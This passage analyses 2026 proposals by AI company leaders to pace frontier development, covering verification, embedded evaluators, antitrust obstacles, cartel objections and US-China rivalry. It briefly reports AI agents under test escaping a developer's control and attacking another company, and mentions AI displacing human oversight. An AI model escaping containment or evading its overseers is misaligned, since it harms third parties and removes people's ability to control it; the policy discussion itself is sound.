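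If institutions stopped needing people, people could still reach agreements with each other, perhaps more easily with AI assistants, but those agreements might achieve very little. Suppose an economy produces 100 and would lose 60 if every worker went on strike. Employers would give up to 60 to end the strike. If AI takes over most of the work and a strike would cost employers only 5, the workers can't win more than 5, even if they coordinate as well as before, because they have less labor to withhold.

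People may keep their votes and property for longer than they keep their bargaining power at work. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and shares in an AI company can pay an income to someone who will never work again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people can still overrule it, replace it or change the institutions that use it. But voting and property rights depend on enforcement by courts, officials and police, and AI may take over that work too.

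The result of the joint-actor test therefore changes over time. Early on, the companies and governments that automate gain from it and would probably choose it together. If they knew that they would eventually lose control too, they might prefer to agree on limits, and failing to do so would be a coordination failure. By the end, if people can no longer change the outcome by acting together, there is no coordination failure, although everyone is worse off. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for early signs, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People would have to act on those signs while automation was still making many of them richer.

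## Agreements among developers to slow down, and the cartel objection

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said the industry should slow down together. Their proposals allow a practical test of the reduction claim. If companies race only because each fears the others, they should welcome a pact that lets them check on one another, and the pact should reduce the danger. If they race because racing is profitable, they may praise the idea but never sign, or sign something that saves them money and leaves outsiders about as exposed to the danger as before.

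A pacing agreement, as proposed, is a joint commitment by AI developers to slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Nobody had signed one by early December 2026, so the evidence comes from companies' statements, the steps they have taken alone, and the obstacles they face.

### From an open letter to a conditional offer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Tens of thousands more people signed, but no lab paused. Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year.

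There are two explanations for this. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that no lab could be confident the others would follow, which is the mistrust of an assurance game. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the labs would have refused a pause even with perfect verification, and their refusal is not evidence of a coordination failure.

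In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the essay's conditions for a meaningful pause required several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same circumstances and to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Tech Trenches called the essay's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

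On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei was among them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not call for a slowdown now. The policy researchers Fist and Khan report that the letter soon had more than 1,300 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it as companies.

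On 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Pacing consensus* as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Six days later came Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI was now speeding up its own development, and in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped its control and attacked another company, Hugging Face. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. His plan had three steps:

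1. **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

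Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad. Infobae adds that this lets others watch what Anthropic does without slowing the company down.

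For the second step, the law firm Holland & Knight describes possible limits. Once a model could exploit software flaws at some agreed success rate, its developer would have to meet specified alignment standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. As the third step, Amodei proposed an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

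His main rivals replied quickly and briefly. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that three days after the essay, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that companies would pace their technology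 safely without regulation. Yet Amodei had said that some of the most useful coordination would need government support.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were not receptive to Amodei's plan. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

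### Endorsements and commitments

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the terms quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

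Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that nobody can enforce it in court, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor and no shared testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nothing in the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

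On 30 November Amodei outlined a five-part law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and submit to independent tests. The government could block unsafe models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further. He paired the outline with the 14-day wait and the delayed training run that Anthropic had adopted on its own.

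| Date | Statement | What it called for | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | A six-month pause | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Anthropic Institute essay | The option of a verified pause | Anthropic "expects" to slow down if rivals verifiably do |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter | Tools for pacing | Nothing |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Common limits and talks with China | Anthropic, then OpenAI, will admit evaluators |
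| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Controls and audits | Six companies will each run their own |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's outline | A law in five parts | Anthropic will wait 14 days and delay one training run |

Only the November promises slow anyone down unconditionally, and they bind one company for as long as it chooses. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. If each wait delays a generation by its full length, six of the voluntary 14-day waits would add 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. Six of the law's 60- to 90-day waits would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly enough by that standard.

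However, companies have sometimes slowed down without a pact. Sharma reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling in the summer, partly because early signs suggested its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI would not have done this if speed were always the better choice for it. But a stolen or uncontrollable model could also ruin its owner, so these delays are better evidence that a company will protect itself than of how much it would give up for outsiders.

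### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed plan for a joint pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose scheme Felstead describes. It starts with a test for dangerous capabilities and runs as follows:

1. **Trigger:** a frontier model fails the test, and its developer stops further work on it.
2. **Notification:** the other developers learn of the failure and stop developing similar models.
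3. **Investigation:** researchers study the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
4. **Resumption:** work starts again once the models meet safety thresholds that the parties defined beforehand.

The scheme reduces what a lab loses by being honest. Suppose a lab's new model fails the test. Pausing for a month would cost the lab 2 in delayed sales, plus another 6 in lost customers if its rivals carry on. Continuing would expose it to an expected loss of 5 from accidents. The lab would rather continue than pause alone and lose 8, but if everyone pauses, it loses only 2, so it would rather pause.

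Now suppose that outsiders would bear most of the damage, so the lab's own expected loss is 1. The lab would then prefer to carry on even if everyone else paused, and would have a reason to hide the failed test. The scheme would work only if somebody else runs the test or can punish the lab for cheating.

An agreement to slow down therefore depends on verification. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown needs cheating to be detected quickly, which embedded evaluators could do. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. But Mowshowitz finds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

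Musk's idea of review by competitors would give inspectors a strong motive to find faults. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate what they find, and a close look at a rival's unreleased product.

Notification also has a drawback. A lab told that a rival's model can break into well-defended networks learns that such a model is possible, and perhaps roughly how much computing power it takes. For the scheme to work, the warning must reach every lab that might build something similar, including any that would treat it as encouragement.

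### Why an effective pact is legally exposed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements are illegal per se, which means that courts treat them as unreasonable without considering the justification. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output.

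Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to restrict the pace of production. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research in which each company still sets its own timetable, but the joint investment would not stop the race.

Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers who said competition was making them careless would be making much the same argument.

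Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and finds that stronger commitments carry greater legal risk. His preferred solution is a statute.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Its contract with an auditor that all the labs use requires it | Intermediate |
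| Formal agreement | It has promised the other labs | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Statute | The law requires it | Largely disappears |

A safety pact needs the same means of verification and enforcement as a cartel. The written commitments, notices and inspection reports that make a pause trustworthy would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that competitors had conspired.

Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But finding out could take years of litigation, and a company's lawyers also have to consider triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from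 demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

The antitrust agencies could reduce some of this uncertainty without a new law. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance committing them to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Amodei went further and asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. Gold (2026) reported an attempt in Congress to provide an exemption in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. However, PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

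### The case that pacing would protect incumbents

Opponents of these agreements reasonably suspect collusion. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) remarks that when three fierce competitors agree on the same day to regulate how fast their products improve, it is usually called a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

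The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how the companies might profit. They spend enormous sums on training because each has to keep up with the others. If all of them slowed down, they could cut that spending without fear that a competitor would overtake them. Expensive safety rules would burden newcomers more than incumbents, and coordination with China could restrain the cheap open models that threaten the incumbents' business.

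The same article draws two historical parallels. During the Great Depression, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, promoted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, an idea that helped shape the National Recovery Administration. Earlier, American railway cartels had lobbied for a rule requiring every company to publish its rates, which seemed to promote openness but made it easy to catch members who secretly gave discounts. Embedded evaluators could serve a similar purpose if they verified an agreement to offer customers less.

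Suppose three labs agree to delay their next models by six months. The labs save 20 in training costs, customers lose 30 from waiting for better products, and the delay spares outsiders an expected harm of *h*. The total gain is 20 − 30 + *h*, or *h* − 10. If *h* is 100, society gains 90 from the pact, but if *h* is 0, society loses 10 and the pact is an ordinary cartel. The labs gain 20 in both cases, so their willingness to sign is no evidence about *h*. When *h* is 0, the pact resembles Game 3, where the labs' failure to cooperate protects everyone else.

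Promises are more informative when the promiser has to give something up to keep them. Il Foglio regards Amodei's first step as credible because Anthropic would give up money, confidentiality and managerial freedom by accepting evaluators. The second and third steps would bind its competitors as well. Il Foglio also asks whether stopping agents from escaping a badly configured test requires a global agreement on the pace of technology, or whether better containment, quick reporting of incidents and full liability might be enough.

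That is a good argument about accidents that companies already know how to prevent. It is weaker if nobody yet knows how to control the next generation of models, because a company can't make up for that ignorance by paying damages afterwards.

Defenders of pacing often reply that they are sincere. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes everyone he knows who signed it means what it says. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere but still objects, because Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The design of the pact matters more than the motives behind it, since sincere people can run a cartel and a company can support a good law out of self-interest.

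The defenders have better answers on the design of the rules. An analysis in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. This protects a start-up that sells a modest chatbot, but not one that hopes to overtake Anthropic. The American Conservative also points out that Swope's plan exempted small firms too. But a cartel would be unlikely to ask, as Amodei does, that companies stay liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the rules, or that states be allowed to pass stricter laws than the federal one.

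Karpf objects more sharply to the evaluators. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who can rely on the government's power to fine a bank, but evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such power. Karpf also asks who will pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers working beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed. Weak evaluators would let a cartel pass as a safety pact and let members of a real safety pact cheat.

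### A duty in law

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed certain thresholds, each company would be obeying the law, which is not a conspiracy. The government would set the conditions for starting and ending a pause, so the companies would have less opportunity to add terms that suited only themselves.

A statute would also cover companies that don't want to slow down, which is Amodei's stated reason for calling regulation the most effective method of pacing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If each of the accord's six corporate signatories independently had a 95% chance of keeping its word for a year, there would be only a 74% chance that all six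 did.

Statutes differ from voluntary pacts in more than enforcement. A pact doesn't restrict risks that its members are willing to accept as a group, but legislators can set limits based on what outsiders could lose.

Legislators can also pass a bad law, or none. In June, Felstead thought action by Congress was the least likely near-term solution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's November proposals. Punto Informatico suggests that the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely but notes that Trump could veto it. Companies that dislike a bill can pool their money to fight it, as some did in the midterm elections. Mowshowitz doubts that compulsory risk reports would much affect a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law.

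Other critics think the outline asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Its supporters do not have to show that companies would prefer a ban, because the bill would impose one.

### Cooperation at home and competition abroad

A pact among American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Amodei's plan has always accounted for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he believes a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In an essay on possible futures for 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It argues for keeping the lead on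 the grounds that whoever has it can shape the rules.

On this view, American companies can slow down because they have a lead over Chinese companies. Suppose the lead is 12 months' worth of progress at full speed. If American companies stop completely and Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead is gone in a year. If American companies go at half speed, it lasts two years. If export controls also cut Chinese progress to half speed, the lead never shrinks, and American companies can stay at half speed indefinitely.

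China sees the controls that allow American companies to slow down as an attempt to hold it back. They give it more reason to make its own chips, to copy American models and to doubt that any treaty offered later is really about safety. An agreement among American companies could therefore end the race between them while intensifying the race with China. The Decoder saw "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in an earlier essay by Amodei, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would wall themselves off from autocracies.

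The joint-actor test can give opposite results at the two levels. American companies that fear one another have a coordination problem, and a pact among them would solve it. The pact would do less for the people endangered by the race between the two countries, most of whom live in neither. They benefit if American developers take more care but lose if China responds by taking less. The net effect depends on how strongly China reacts, which the proposals so far do not estimate.

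The race between states also makes a pact between companies harder to reach, because Trump has used the danger that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules at home. That might be a reason to begin with China, although Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives the two governments information, the first thing actors need to coordinate, but it sets no limits and provides no verification. The same month, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. According to KBC's *China, US, and Russia agree on four-point framework for global stability*, the declaration covered reform of the United Nations, energy security, nuclear risk and state sovereignty. The three leaders agreed to discuss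 reducing nuclear risks, but AI was not among the declaration's subjects.

Amodei has not said whether he would want everyone to stop if everyone could. In June, Anthropic expected to pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that included them would remove that concern. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, would still apply. Mowshowitz has asked him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, then Anthropic would refuse to stop whatever other developers did, and only its reluctance to slow down could be a coordination failure.
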